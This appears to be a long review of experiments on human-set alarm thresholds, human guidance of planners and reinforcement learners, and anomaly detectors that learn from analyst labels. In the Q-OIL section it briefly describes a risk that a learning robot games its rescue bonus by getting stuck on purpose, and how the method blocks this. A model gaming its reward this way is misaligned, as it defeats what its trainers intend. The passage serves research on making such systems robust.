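| Faulty products | Costlier error | Best setting | Students shown predictive values | Students shown hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Miss | 0.9 | 1.72 | 0.38 |
| 15% | False alarm | 2.6 | 1.92 | 1.17 |
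| 85% | Miss | −2.6 | −1.88 | −0.77 |
| 85% | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.73 | −0.04 |
| 30% (second experiment) | False alarm | 1.7 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| 85% (second experiment) | False alarm | −0.9 | −1.61 | −0.34 |
| 30% (second experiment) | Miss | −0.9 | 0.39 | −0.41 |

The students did worse than these averages suggest. The hit rates that Botzer and colleagues list correspond to a d′ of 2.5, which can be used to calculate how many points other strategies would have lost in the first experiment. Perfect thresholds would have lost about 4.9 points per product. Someone who always left the line at 0 and obeyed every light would have lost about 9.0. The best group did barely better than that, and the other two groups did worse.

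Besides setting poor thresholds, the students went against the light in 5–10% of cases, although they had no other information. Their settings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 at each fault rate. If everyone in the predictive-values group had used the group's average settings and obeyed the lights, the loss would have been roughly 5.5 points instead of 8.67. This is a reason to average several people's proposed settings, though Botzer and colleagues did not try it.

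### Sluggish beta

*Sluggish beta* is the habit of moving a threshold the right way but not far enough, so that it ends up too low when it should be high and too high when it should be low. The students who saw hit and false-alarm rates did this in all seven situations in the table. Across the three groups in the first experiment, the average threshold moved by 1.9 between the two fault rates, while the best threshold moved by 3.5. When the costs changed, the average threshold moved by less than 0.5, while the best one moved by 1.7, and practice did not improve this adjustment.

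The same pattern appears when people are not given a control to adjust. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) briefly showed 319 online participants two squares of dots and asked which had more. Sometimes a message beforehand said that one side was three times as likely to be right, or that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. The researchers inferred each person's cutoff from the answers. When the message said the left was more likely to be right, the median cutoff was 0.58, and the best possible cutoff was 0.76. When the message was about rewards, the median was 0.19, and the best possible cutoff was 0.69.

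The first shortfall, unlike the one on rewards, may be less of a mistake than it looks. The favoured side was right only 66% of the time, or odds of about two to one, and the best cutoff for those odds was a little under 0.5. People therefore moved their cutoffs further than the true odds justified, though not as far as the stated odds did. The researchers gave no feedback after each answer, so people had little reason to doubt the stated odds.

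One possible explanation is that people dislike being wrong. Adjusting a threshold to the odds makes them right more often, but adjusting it to the harm each kind of error does makes them wrong more often, because they accept many minor errors to avoid a few serious ones. If so, people should be better at adjusting a threshold in advance when trouble is more likely than when it would do more harm. The parents with the baby monitor have both reasons to adjust theirs, and this evidence suggests they would give too little weight to the harm.

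### Why predictive values helped with the odds but not the costs

After the second experiment, Botzer and colleagues asked the students how they had chosen their settings. A common answer was that they looked for a setting that gave about 95% confidence in one kind of result and about 85% in the other. The settings in both experiments fit a similar rule, with one figure near 95% and the other at 80% or more. The students had all taken statistics courses, where 95% is a conventional standard, but none mentioned this as a reason.

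People who apply this rule to predictive values respond to the odds almost by accident. When faults become rarer, a red light at the old setting is less likely to be right, so the student sees the percentage fall and raises the threshold until it recovers. But when the costs change, the percentages on the screen do not, so the student has no prompt to move the threshold. In the batch with 15% faulty products and costly misses, only about 72% of red lights are correct at the best setting. The students chose a stricter setting, at which 82% were correct, and missed more faults as a result. They seemed to find it hard to accept that a good setting could have a mediocre percentage of correct red lights.

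For students who saw hit and false-alarm rates, the same rule kept the line near the middle of the bar, because those rates do not depend on how common faults are. With this detector, keeping both the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate above 80% requires a setting between −1.02 and 1.02. But when 15% of products are faulty and false alarms are costly, the best setting is 2.6, which catches only 58% of faults. This group did respond somewhat more to costs, moving the line by about 0.75 in the first experiment, compared with less than 0.2 for the predictive-values group.

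Predictive values could be a dangerous guide when events are very rare. Botzer and colleagues point out that with fewer than one fault in 1,000, someone who insisted on a predictive value of 80% would choose an extremely high threshold and detect very little. The problem is already severe at a base rate of 1%. The detector from the earlier worked example, which has a d′ of 2, would need a cutoff of about 3.7 for 80% of its alarms to be correct. It would then catch under 5% of events, and losses would be three times those at the best setting, where only 5% of alarms are real.

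The predictive value can mislead the person who sets the threshold, but it helps the person who answers the alarms, so hiding it from everyone would not solve the problem. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note that most warnings of rare dangers are false, even when they come from a very sensitive detector with a strict threshold, and that operators often respond slowly or not at all. According to research by Papastavrou and Lehto, which Botzer and colleagues cite, operators comply more with alarms when they know the predictive value. They expect some false alarms and don't conclude that the system is broken.

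### Human settings against computed ones

In 1998 Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen compared people who adjusted a warning threshold themselves with people who used a threshold that a computer set to the optimum. According to Botzer and colleagues, the two groups performed almost equally well, even though the first group moved the threshold in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

The two findings are compatible because a moderately wrong threshold often does little harm. In the batch with 15% faulty products and heavily penalized misses, the students who saw predictive values set ln β at twice its best value. By the same calculation as before, this would raise the expected loss only from 5.6 points per product to 6.3. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), a reanalysis of laboratory classification choices, reports a similar result. It groups people by how they combined prior odds with evidence,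 and compares their decisions with those of someone who combines them perfectly. The two groups with clearly faulty rules still had efficiency scores of 96.2% and 94.5%.

But a near-tie does not show that human adjustment is useful, because if the computer can already find the best threshold, people who match it only add work. Wrong adjustments can also do harm when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In the worked example, keeping the old cutoff after the base rate rose from 1% to 10% more than doubled the expected loss, and moving it in the wrong direction would have been worse.

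The computed threshold also has to suit the person who hears the alarm. *An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) compared two thresholds in a driving simulator, where drivers earned money for making safe decisions about overtaking. One threshold was best for a detector acting alone, and produced no misses but many false alarms. The other was best for the driver and the warning as a team, and produced some misses but no false alarms. Drivers did best with the team threshold. With the detector's threshold, four of the ten sometimes ignored the warning and made risky attempts to pass, possibly because of earlier false alarms. They still did better than with a warning that never sounded.

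Letting people choose the threshold can itself be beneficial. Wiczorek and Zirk (2019), in *Using warning systems with adaptable thresholds*, gave some participants in a simulated computer-security task a warning system fixed at the usual low threshold and let others choose their own. Those who could choose trusted the system more, complied with more of its alarms and performed better, with a lower workload. But they tended to choose high thresholds, so they probably had fewer false alarms than the control group. A fixed high threshold might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include one. The participants most willing to take financial risks chose the highest thresholds, and that willingness is a poor basis for setting a shared alarm.

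People's preferences are also not a reliable sign of which setting works. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, asked 47 people to correct spelling mistakes using an imperfect spell-checker, which highlighted suspect words without suggesting corrections. Which of two thresholds worked better depended on the editor's ability and the difficulty of the passage. For the more able editors on the easier passages, the more sensitive setting reduced errors by 30%. But people were not significantly more likely to prefer the setting they had done better with.

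Gadala and colleagues use collision warnings to explain why designers can't easily guess how sensitive an alarm should be. Novice drivers miss more dangers, which suggests giving them a more sensitive alarm. But they may also brake suddenly at false alarms that an expert would ignore, so a less sensitive one might be safer. Only a trial with the particular alarm and drivers can show which effect is larger.

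### How much feedback people need

Meyer and Sheridan (2017) conclude in *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* that users often cannot identify the best threshold, because they react strongly to false alarms and the information they need is hard to collect.

The worked example shows how large both obstacles can be. With the best cutoff for a base rate of 1%, the operator hears roughly 100 false alarms for each miss. The false alarms are a constant nuisance, and the operator may never learn of the miss. The operator would naturally want to make the detector less sensitive, even though the cutoff is already right.

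Even an operator who learns of every miss may need many cases to tell whether a detector catches 84% of events or 99%. A run of 20 events without a miss would be fairly good evidence for the higher figure, since a detector that catches 84% would manage it only 3% of the time. Seeing 20 events takes about 2,000 cases at a base rate of 1%, or about 200 at 10%. A mail filter could process that many in a day or two, but a warship's crew could not wait for 20 missiles to find out how reliable its detector is. For rare and serious events, the feedback has to come from recorded cases or simulations.

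The students in the factory experiment had unusually good feedback, because the screen showed them after every product whether it was faulty. Even so, ten products at a fault rate of 15% contain an average of only 1.5 faults. The students' settings moved somewhat closer to the formula's during each batch, mainly because the students responded more to the fault rate.

Longer practice helps people set thresholds, but they still react to chance. In *Suboptimal Criterion Learning in Static and Dynamic Environments* (Norton, Fleming and colleagues, 2017), ten observers sorted tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories. In one task they set the dividing line before each ellipse appeared, then saw which category it belonged to. Over many trials they converged on the best position. Their average error was about 7 degrees, roughly the same as when they copied the angle of a line. But they kept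 moving the dividing line after long training, even when the categories stayed the same. The model that fitted most observers best gave extra weight to the latest ellipses.

That habit is useful when the world is changing, and when Norton and colleagues let the categories drift, the observers followed them. In a stable world it adds error. The task had equal odds and no difference in costs, so it tests only whether people can learn where the two curves lie. Designers could still apply the result by showing operators a summary of many cases instead of the last few, and perhaps by limiting how often operators can change the setting.

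A person who sets thresholds also needs to apply the same rule each time. Michigan Tech's *Husky's Research Helps Navy AI Systems Make Better Choices* describes a 2025 study of this by Elijah Nieman, a doctoral student, at the US Naval Research Laboratory. He showed people recruited online S-shaped curves, some steep, some shallow and some distorted, and asked them to mark where each one dropped from high to low. He repeated some curves to check whether a person marked the same place again.

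In the early results, most people were consistent and only a few changed their rule dramatically. People placed the drop more consistently on steep curves, even heavily distorted ones, than on shallow ones. This task has no correct answer, and people can be consistently wrong, as the sluggish students were, but a consistent error is easier to correct. If an officer always moves a threshold half as far as the formula requires, software could double the move. Nieman plans to use the responses to train systems to match the judgments of human analysts. Those systems would reproduce any such bias unless someone corrected it first.

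### Who should choose the setting

Botzer and colleagues recommend that software calculate and set the threshold automatically whenever possible. That seems right for their factory, where the program already knew the fault rate and the costs, and a student's adjustments could only introduce errors. Outside the laboratory, these numbers are usually uncertain, and a person may have a better idea of them than the software does. For example, a crew may have heard that an attack is likely tonight, or know that an airliner is due to pass overhead. It would make sense to ask people how likely an event is and how serious each kind of error would be, and let the software calculate the threshold. Sluggish beta would then do less harm, since nobody would be adjusting the threshold by eye. But these experiments cannot show whether people would give good estimates, because the experimenters gave the students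 both the fault rate and the costs.

The students in the factory experiments had no deadline for choosing a setting, though they took only 10 to 17 seconds on average. The lack of a deadline matters less here, because people who change a threshold in advance usually have time to think too. The low stakes are a more serious limit. A student could win at most about $7 in the first experiment and $4 in the second. A commander who might lose a ship would presumably take more care over the consequences of a miss, but might also overreact to them.

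If a person has to set the threshold, the display should include the costs of misses and false alarms. It could show the expected number of each per night at every setting, along with the total expected loss. Botzer and colleagues did not test such a display, but it would correct the main weakness of predictive values, which is that they stay the same when the costs change.

In the two-threshold systems that Muric and Minton simulated, many pairs of thresholds gave lower accuracy than another pair that needed the same amount of human review or less. Software can also discard these pairs and let people choose among the rest, where more accuracy requires more review.

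Some users don't want to set a threshold freely. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), eight people tried a system that marks arousals, or brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. Three thought its low threshold was appropriate, one wanted it lower, and four wanted it higher, mostly because deleting false marks took longer than adding a few missing ones. Six of the eight opposed a slider for adjusting it. The study suggests offering two or three vetted presets instead. With so few users this is weak evidence, but presets would suit fast decision loops, since engineers can test each one on recorded cases beforehand and a crew can switch between them without judging how far to move the threshold.

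## Experiments with planners and learning systems that take human guidance

A threshold gives people only one number to change. They can change more in a planner, which works out who should do what and when, or in a system that learns by trial and error. In either, a person can change the *goal*, which is what the system counts as a good result, or the *search*, which is where it looks for one. In a learning system, a person can also change the *reward*, the score the system receives as it practises, or single *actions*, by briefly taking the controls. For example, someone planning a drive changes the goal by asking for the cheapest route instead of the quickest, and the search by telling the software to try only roads west of the river.

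Mistakes are easier to notice in some kinds of guidance than in others. If the roads west of the river are slow, the predicted arrival time will show it. A wrong goal is harder to notice, because the software judges the route by the goal the driver gave it and will report that the route is excellent.

### Guiding a planner for unmanned vehicles

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested a planner that directs three aircraft and a boat in a simulated mission to find, track and destroy moving targets. The vehicles divide the work by auction. Each vehicle bids on a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder gets it. With four vehicles and ten tasks, the auction takes less than a second.

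However, the planner plans only four waypoints ahead for a searching vehicle, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. The operator cannot steer a vehicle directly but can mark a distant area as worth searching, or ask how the plan would change if it included a particular task. The operator also identifies targets and approves each new plan and each shot.

Participants ran three ten-minute missions, with a prompt to consider a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. For comparison, one operator ran 27 missions, accepting every plan and never adding a search area. The vehicles found up to 50% more targets in the guided missions, and over 20% more at every prompting rate. They also covered up to 30% more ground with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but not significantly more at 120 seconds. Guidance made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked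 targets already found, or to how many they destroyed. Tracking depends on fast, exact calculation, whereas people are fairly good at guessing where a target might be.

These results come from only nine of the 31 participants. Cummings and colleagues excluded the other 22, who ignored some or all of the prompts and did significantly worse. The 50% figure is therefore closer to what the most cooperative third of operators can add than to what an average operator would add. The unguided missions also covered more ground when the planner updated less often, so some of the advantage in ground covered may reflect a poorly chosen update interval, which a designer could correct without an operator.

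In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues used the same planner but let people change its *objective function*, the formula that scores each plan. The formula had five parts: covering ground, carrying out the operator's search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Selecting a part set its weight to 1. Unselected parts had a weight of 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0. Ten people could select any combination of parts, ten could select only one at a time, and ten worked with a fixed formula. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions, one of which had orders that changed every five minutes.

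The three groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance, though with ten people in each, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Those who could select several goals answered questions about the mission more accurately and were more confident. Those limited to one goal found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first. But three of them destroyed a target while the orders forbade it, which nobody in the other groups did. They changed the goal about 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could combine goals, and Clare and colleagues think this extra work made errors more likely. One participant with the fullest control still wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

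The experiment had no missions in which the planner ran without guidance. It also could not easily show the main benefit of letting people change a goal, which is that they can correct the designer's formula when it may be wrong. Clare and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Forest and others, in which six people planned drone missions in advance. The plans that scored best on mission time and target value came from an interface that did not let people change the weights. The participants said afterwards that they had also considered risk. If risk matters, their plans may have been better than their scores indicated.

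### Steering a search

When people guide only the search, the goal stays fixed, so it is easier to tell whether they helped. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) describes software in which the user marks each part of the current solution as free to move, fixed, or movable only when another part displaces it. These marks can greatly reduce the number of solutions to search. For example, seven items in a row have 5,040 possible orders. If the software can only swap neighbours and the user fixes the third item, no other item can cross it, and only 48 orders remain.

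Four students, each with two to four hours of training, guided search software for ten minutes per problem. They planned delivery routes in some problems and rearranged diagrams in others so that fewer lines crossed. The same search method running alone needed an average of 61 minutes to match the guided result on the routes and 79 minutes on the diagrams. After two and a half hours, the unguided search had beaten the guided result on 16 of 20 delivery problems and 9 of 20 diagrams.

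On a standard set of truck-routing problems, 90 minutes of computing followed by 90 minutes of human guidance produced solutions that needed an average of 11.88 trucks. The software's solutions without guidance needed an average of 12.06 after 20 hours. But people found it hard to guide a search for the best way to fold a simplified protein, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive. An automatic search that the researchers developed with the same software set records on that problem without human guidance.

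Fast decision loops leave far less than ten minutes for human guidance. In *Investigating Human-Computer Optimization*, Scott, Lesh and Klau (2001) had three experienced users choose which customers the software could move between trucks, then let it search for two minutes. For the first 30 to 40 seconds, all three did clearly better than an unguided search, but only one was still ahead at the end. In a follow-up test, two novices were both ahead after two minutes, so it is uncertain whether the early lead usually fades. The two minutes also excluded the time people spent studying the map before the search began.

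The experienced users were better at deciding when to stop the search. They stopped after 57 seconds on average, by which time they had 74–81% of the improvement available in two minutes. Always stopping at 60 seconds would have given 68%. They were much worse at picking individual customers whose reassignment would improve the routes. The three users were right 9%, 16% and 19% of the time, while random choices would have been right 11% of the time.

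### GUIDE: ratings as rewards

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error from rewards. It is slow when rewards are rare, because the learner has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success. A person watching can tell it much sooner whether it is getting closer. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *GUIDE*, built a system around such feedback and tested it with 50 people. Most studies of this kind at the time had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers.

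The rater watches the agent play and moves a mouse over a scale to show how well it is doing. This gives a number between −1 and 1 at every step. Since people react late, the software matches each rating to what the agent was doing one second earlier, or two seconds in the slowest game. It then adds the rating to the game's own reward:

r = r_human + r_game

The agent learns from the sum, so it gets useful information at every step instead of only at the end. Meanwhile, a second neural network learns to predict the person's rating from what the agent sees and does. After ten minutes the person leaves, and the predicted ratings replace the real ones for another ten minutes.

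The raters had no training in the tasks, which were a bowling game, a search for treasure in a maze and a chase through a maze. In bowling, the ratings made little difference. In the mazes, the guided agents' success rate was up to 30% higher than with the same learning algorithm and no rater, and they reached the unguided agents' level in half the training time. Raters who did well on tests such as mentally rotating shapes also tended to train better agents. Guided agents learned to explore the treasure maze sooner, but the unguided ones explored about as well by the end of training, so part of the benefit was faster learning.

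### When a model replaces the rater

In GUIDE, human raters were present for the first ten minutes, and a model replaced them for the next ten. Every rater left at the same point, so the experiment does not show how much better the agents would have become if the raters had stayed. But all the ratings were recorded, and Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used them to look for weaknesses in that model.

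They found that a rater often gave very different ratings to similar behaviour, especially in the mazes. They suggest that people praise an agent for wandering at first, because at least it is trying, and later mark it down for the same thing. A model that predicts ratings from behaviour alone cannot represent this change. If wandering earned 0.6 early on and −0.2 later, the model would learn a rating of about 0.2, which matches neither.

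Ji and Chen's solution is to use only comparisons between moments close together. Each five-second window contains ten ratings and therefore 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. The software then fits a reward, R, so that the probability of a person preferring behaviour A to behaviour B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Only the difference between the two rewards matters here, so a rater who becomes stricter over ten minutes does little harm. A second version trains one such model for each rater and uses a vote among the models to decide which behaviour is better.

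Both versions took over from GUIDE's saved agents at the moment the raters had left, so the human input was the same and only its replacement differed. Comparisons from a single rater worked better than imitated ratings if that rater's feedback was good. Voting worked well across raters, and in the more complex tasks it beat the reward written by experts that Zhang and colleagues had treated as an upper limit. So at least some of what GUIDE lost when people left came from copying their ratings too literally.

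Comparisons do not remove a mistake that the rater makes consistently. In the treasure maze, the game takes away 1 point for every step and gives 10 for reaching the treasure. A rater who gave full marks for every step of wandering would exactly cancel the step penalty. If the rater always preferred wandering, comparisons would also train the agent to wander. A person who stayed might notice the wandering and change their mind, but the model would keep rewarding it. Voting helps only if most of the other raters do not make the same mistake.

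People can also rate an agent's behaviour without watching it live. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated recorded clips of an agent. They often gave different ratings to clips that the task's own score treated as nearly equal, but agents trained on their ratings still performed about as well as agents trained on ratings computed from the score. This is encouraging for fast loops because people can play a recording as slowly as they need. However, eight raters are very few, and a recording cannot show them the new mistakes that an agent makes after training.

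### Advising a learner that plays faster than its teacher

Advice on single actions is harder to give, because the game has moved on by the time a person sees the mistake. *Let’s Do the Time Warp Again*, by Burn, Crabbe and Hwa, tests Time Warp, an interface that lets a teacher pause training and return to an earlier moment. The teacher watches an agent learn the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and presses a key to freeze training. The teacher then steps back through up to 50 recent moments, picks the one where things went wrong and takes over from there. The software restores both the game and the agent's knowledge to their state at that moment. The teacher plays for as long as they like, then hands back control.

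The agent learns from the teacher's moves just as it learns from its own. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each move it shifts this estimate a little towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, the maximum is over the actions then available, and γ, here 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. A teacher's move changes what the agent experiences, but the game still decides whether the move was any good. If the teacher steers the frog under a car, the agent learns to avoid that.

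The 49 teachers were college students who each had at most ten minutes, and most used up their allowance of 5,000 actions early in training. The agents then practised alone for the rest of about 5,000 attempts. They reached an average score of 41, compared with 26 for agents that had no advice. Agents advised by trained computer players scored 42 to 45, but somebody must first train those players.

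Agents whose teachers had seemed worse did slightly better in the end. Burn and colleagues divided the teachers by how well their agents played at the end of the lesson. After further practice, the agents that had played worse averaged 42, and those that had played better averaged 39. They suggest that the weaker teachers led their agents through more of the game, which gave the agents more to learn from later. The difference was statistically significant, but it may be less certain than it looks because the researchers ran 30 continuations from each lesson, not 30 independent lessons.

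In this experiment, the agents clearly benefited from running unattended. Their average score was about 12 when the teachers left, so most of the improvement came afterwards. They kept learning from the game's own score, whereas GUIDE's agents also had to learn from an imitation of a person's feedback. An engineer who can measure success reliably has less need for a human teacher to stay.

### Robots that learn from corrections

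Robot researchers now use a similar approach without the rewinding. A person watches a robot practise and takes over when it gets into difficulty, and the robot learns from both its own movements and the person's. Researchers often use simulated people in early tests of the software, because real people are slow and expensive. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, checked whether these simulations were realistic. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

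People stepped in when the robot had stopped making progress for a while, rather than as soon as it made a bad move, as is commonly assumed. The robot's moves just before an intervention were about as good as its moves at other times. People's corrections were worse than the best available action, and often followed a different plan from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated people who react to stalled progress, six learning methods ranked in the same order as with real people. The usual simulations of people predicted this order less well.

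Since the corrections are imperfect, Q-OIL treats them as suggestions about what to try. It adds a bonus, b, to the estimated value of whatever the person did. The danger is that the robot might learn to get stuck so that someone will rescue it and earn it the bonus. With one set of estimates, a bonus of 1 and a γ of 0.95, the action just before the rescue would gain 0.95 and the one before that about 0.90. Q-OIL therefore keeps two sets of estimates and moves them towards different targets:

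Task estimate: r + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

Optimistic estimate: r + b + γ × Q_task(s′, a′)

The robot chooses its actions using the optimistic estimate, but both targets look ahead using the task estimate, which contains no bonus. The bonus therefore does not spread from the correction to the mistakes that led to it. It also fades as the robot improves and people step in less often. Success rates were 10–50% higher than with competing methods, in simulation and on real robots. Q-OIL also improved large pretrained robot models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements, on two tasks that required two arms.

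This is a considerable advance on GUIDE, from mazes on a screen to physical robots, but it still requires someone to watch during training. Taking over also demands more skill than rating, and *CueLearner* (2025) proposes a compromise in which people choose from a short list how an action should change. None of these methods would let people correct a tokamak's magnets during a discharge, because anyone who waited for progress to stall would be far too late, but people could correct a slowed-down simulation of the discharge beforehand.

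### When the algorithm adapts faster than its user

In all these experiments, both the person and the system learn, and each can interfere with the other's learning. The telecommunications company Orange describes a University of Washington study in which 14 people used their forearm muscles to move a cursor and follow a target. Sixty-four electrodes picked up the muscle signals, and a program called a decoder translated them into cursor movement. The decoder recalibrated itself every 20 seconds to suit its user, while the user was learning how different contractions moved the cursor.

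People did worse and changed their own muscle patterns less when the decoder recalibrated faster, probably because it kept changing before they could work out what it did. Orange's summary doesn't give the size of the effect, but the reasoning applies to anyone who has to learn how a system responds. An officer who has learned that one step on a dial adds ten false alarms a night can no longer rely on that if the software retrains itself overnight. Designers could keep the system fixed during a shift and announce changes between shifts, though it would then adapt more slowly.

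Frequent updates may also have hurt performance in the vehicle-planning experiment. Guided missions found fewer targets when prompts came every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds. But the planner itself seemed to search less well when it updated often, so the operators' limits may not be the reason.

### Where failure is expensive

These results are hard to apply to a power station or a warship, where mistakes do real damage, because the agent in the game can lose thousands of frogs harmlessly while it learns. The best explanation for the surprising success of Time Warp's weaker teachers is that they made their agents explore, and exploring on real machinery includes trying things that break it. Rewinding is also possible only because the game is software. An engineer who wanted to teach a real controller this way would need a simulator accurate enough that what the controller learned there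 would also work on the real machinery.

The vehicle missions were also simplified. In Cummings and colleagues' version, no vehicle could be destroyed. In Clare and colleagues' version, the sensors never missed a target within range or reported one that was not there. The targets in both followed fixed paths and did not try to hide, so the experiments provide little evidence about guiding a planner against an enemy who is trying to mislead the operator. Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012), in *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, used somewhat more realistic conditions by flying vehicles outdoors, with vehicle failures and an uncertain environment.

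Nearly all the participants were also beginners who worked for a few minutes or hours. Professionals would know the system better and might give much better guidance, but they would also have to stay alert for months while the system seldom needed help. No experiment here lasted long enough to test that.

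## Experiments with anomaly detectors, with and without human labels

An *anomaly detector* searches a large set of cases for the few that a person should review, such as break-ins among millions of network records. Often nobody can say in advance what those cases look like, so the detector, unlike a game-playing agent, has no score to learn from. People can guide it by labelling some of the cases it flags or, without labelling any, by deciding beforehand how many it may flag.

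### Rare cases and important cases

An unsupervised detector learns what ordinary data look like and gives its highest scores to whatever differs most. It therefore finds rare cases, most of which may be harmless. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, tested nine such detectors on company ledgers, where auditors have time to check only a few entries. On a synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, for each of five detectors, at least 96 of the 100 highest-scoring entries were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as rent and wages.

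Important cases can also look ordinary, as when an attacker tries to imitate normal behaviour. Das, Wong and colleagues point out in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery* (2016) that statistics alone cannot solve this problem. The designer has to find measurements on which attackers and ordinary users differ.

A supervised detector can learn from its labels that rent is harmless, but it recognises only events that resemble its labelled examples. Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony (2019) describe this problem at military bases in *Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool*. A system trained on labelled threats may recognise a man with a gun, but it cannot react to a kind of threat that nobody has labelled. Their unsupervised system can flag new kinds of behaviour, though much of what it flags may be harmless.

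A selection specialised for one kind of signal can even hinder the search for another. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, reports an example from the search for unknown particles in *jets*, narrow sprays of particles. A selection designed for jets with two prongs helped to find a simulated two-pronged signal, but for a three-pronged signal it did markedly worse than no selection at all.

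Labels also don't help if the detector's input lacks the evidence needed to identify an anomaly. Gronewald and colleagues trained a supervised detector for comparison, and 83 of the 100 entries it ranked first were anomalies. But the first 1,000 included none of the 20 entries that cleared an earlier entry for a different amount. The detector scored each entry on its own, so it could not compare the two amounts.

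### Active Anomaly Discovery

*DQS* (2025) notes that unsupervised methods are inherently incompatible with labelled data, because they have no obvious way to use labels. Das and colleagues' Active Anomaly Discovery solves this with a detector that combines many simple parts and uses the labels to adjust each part's weight.

Each part is a histogram of one random mixture of the measurements. A case that falls where the histogram is nearly empty is surprising, and its surprise, s, is the negative logarithm of the density there. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of these surprises:

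score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_M s_M

All the weights start equal. The program shows the analyst the case with the highest score, and the analyst says whether it is an anomaly. The program then recalculates the weights, rescores every case and shows the highest-scoring case that the analyst has not yet seen. This continues until the analyst has given a fixed number of answers, usually under 100.

The new weights have to balance several aims. Known anomalies should score above the cutoff for the top 3% of cases, and known harmless cases should score below it. No harmless case should outscore an anomaly. The weights should also stay close to equal, because the original detector was fairly good and a few answers are weak evidence for changing it. Until the analyst finds an anomaly, the case at the cutoff stands in for one.

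Suppose a security analyst has records of 100 computers, and the detector has just two histograms, one of how much data each computer sent and one of how many machines it contacted. The table lists the three highest-scoring computers before and after the analyst's first answer.

| Computer | Surprise: data sent | Surprise: machines contacted | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup server | 6 | 1 | 4.95 | 4.4 |
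| Video editor's computer | 5 | 1.5 | 4.60 | 4.2 |
| Laptop | 2 | 4 | 4.24 | 4.4 |

The analyst marks the backup server as harmless, since its job is to send a lot of data. With the method's default settings, the weights move from 0.71 each to 0.6 for data sent and 0.8 for machines contacted. The server's score falls to that of the laptop, which was at the 3% mark and stood in for an anomaly. The video editor's computer, which also stood out mainly for sending data, falls below both. Because of this feedback, the analyst sees the laptop next instead of the video editor's computer. If the analyst had called the server an anomaly, the weights would have stayed the same, because the server already scored above the mark and there was no known harmless case to rank it against.

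Das and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, including mammograms, network intrusions and a forest survey. Anomalies made up between 0.9% and 7% of the cases. With 60 answers on the smaller datasets and 100 on the larger ones, the method always did better than the same detector without feedback. The paper plots the gains as curves and gives no overall figure. Feedback could add little on readings from the space shuttle, because nearly all the cases at the top of the original list were already anomalies.

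### Answers that train a second detector

Analysts' answers can also train a separate, supervised detector, as in AI2, a 2016 security system from MIT and the company PatternEx. Its unsupervised detectors picked out unusual activity, analysts confirmed which events were attacks, and a supervised model learned from their decisions. The unsupervised detectors kept running alongside it, so the system could still flag attacks unlike any the analysts had labelled.

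In *AI2*, Arnaldo, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues tested their system on 3.6 billion log lines. Its detection rate was on average 3.41 times that of an unsupervised detector, with a fifth of the false positives. The data covered three months, according to MIT CSAIL's *System predicts 85 percent of cyber-attacks using input from human experts*. These figures are ten years old and come from a single dataset. Das and colleagues built their own version of AI2 and found that its success depended on how many cases it had to search. It beat Active Anomaly Discovery on 2,000 cases from the forest survey but did poorly on the full set of 286,048, because it had difficulty finding its first anomalies within 100 answers.

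### Faster updates

*Incorporating Interactive User Feedback through Precision Matrix Adjustments for High-Dimensional Anomaly Detection* (Dinkins, Wong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that typically updates in under 0.2 seconds after an analyst's answer. A leading deep-learning method took 17 to 26 seconds when the researchers made it update after each answer. The paper cites a rule of thumb that a delay of over one second interrupts a user's train of thought and a delay of over ten seconds loses their attention.

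Their detector scores a case, x, by its distance from the average case, μ:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ A (x − μ)

The matrix A sets the weight of each direction. At first, directions in which the data vary little get more weight. When the analyst confirms an anomaly, the program increases the weight of that case's direction, so similar cases get higher scores. If the analyst calls the case harmless, the program lowers that weight instead.

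In 20 image tests, images of one kind of object counted as normal and a few images of other objects counted as anomalies. Fifty answers raised the average F1, a combined measure of false alarms and misses, from 0.48 to 0.61. On one set of network attacks, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.79.

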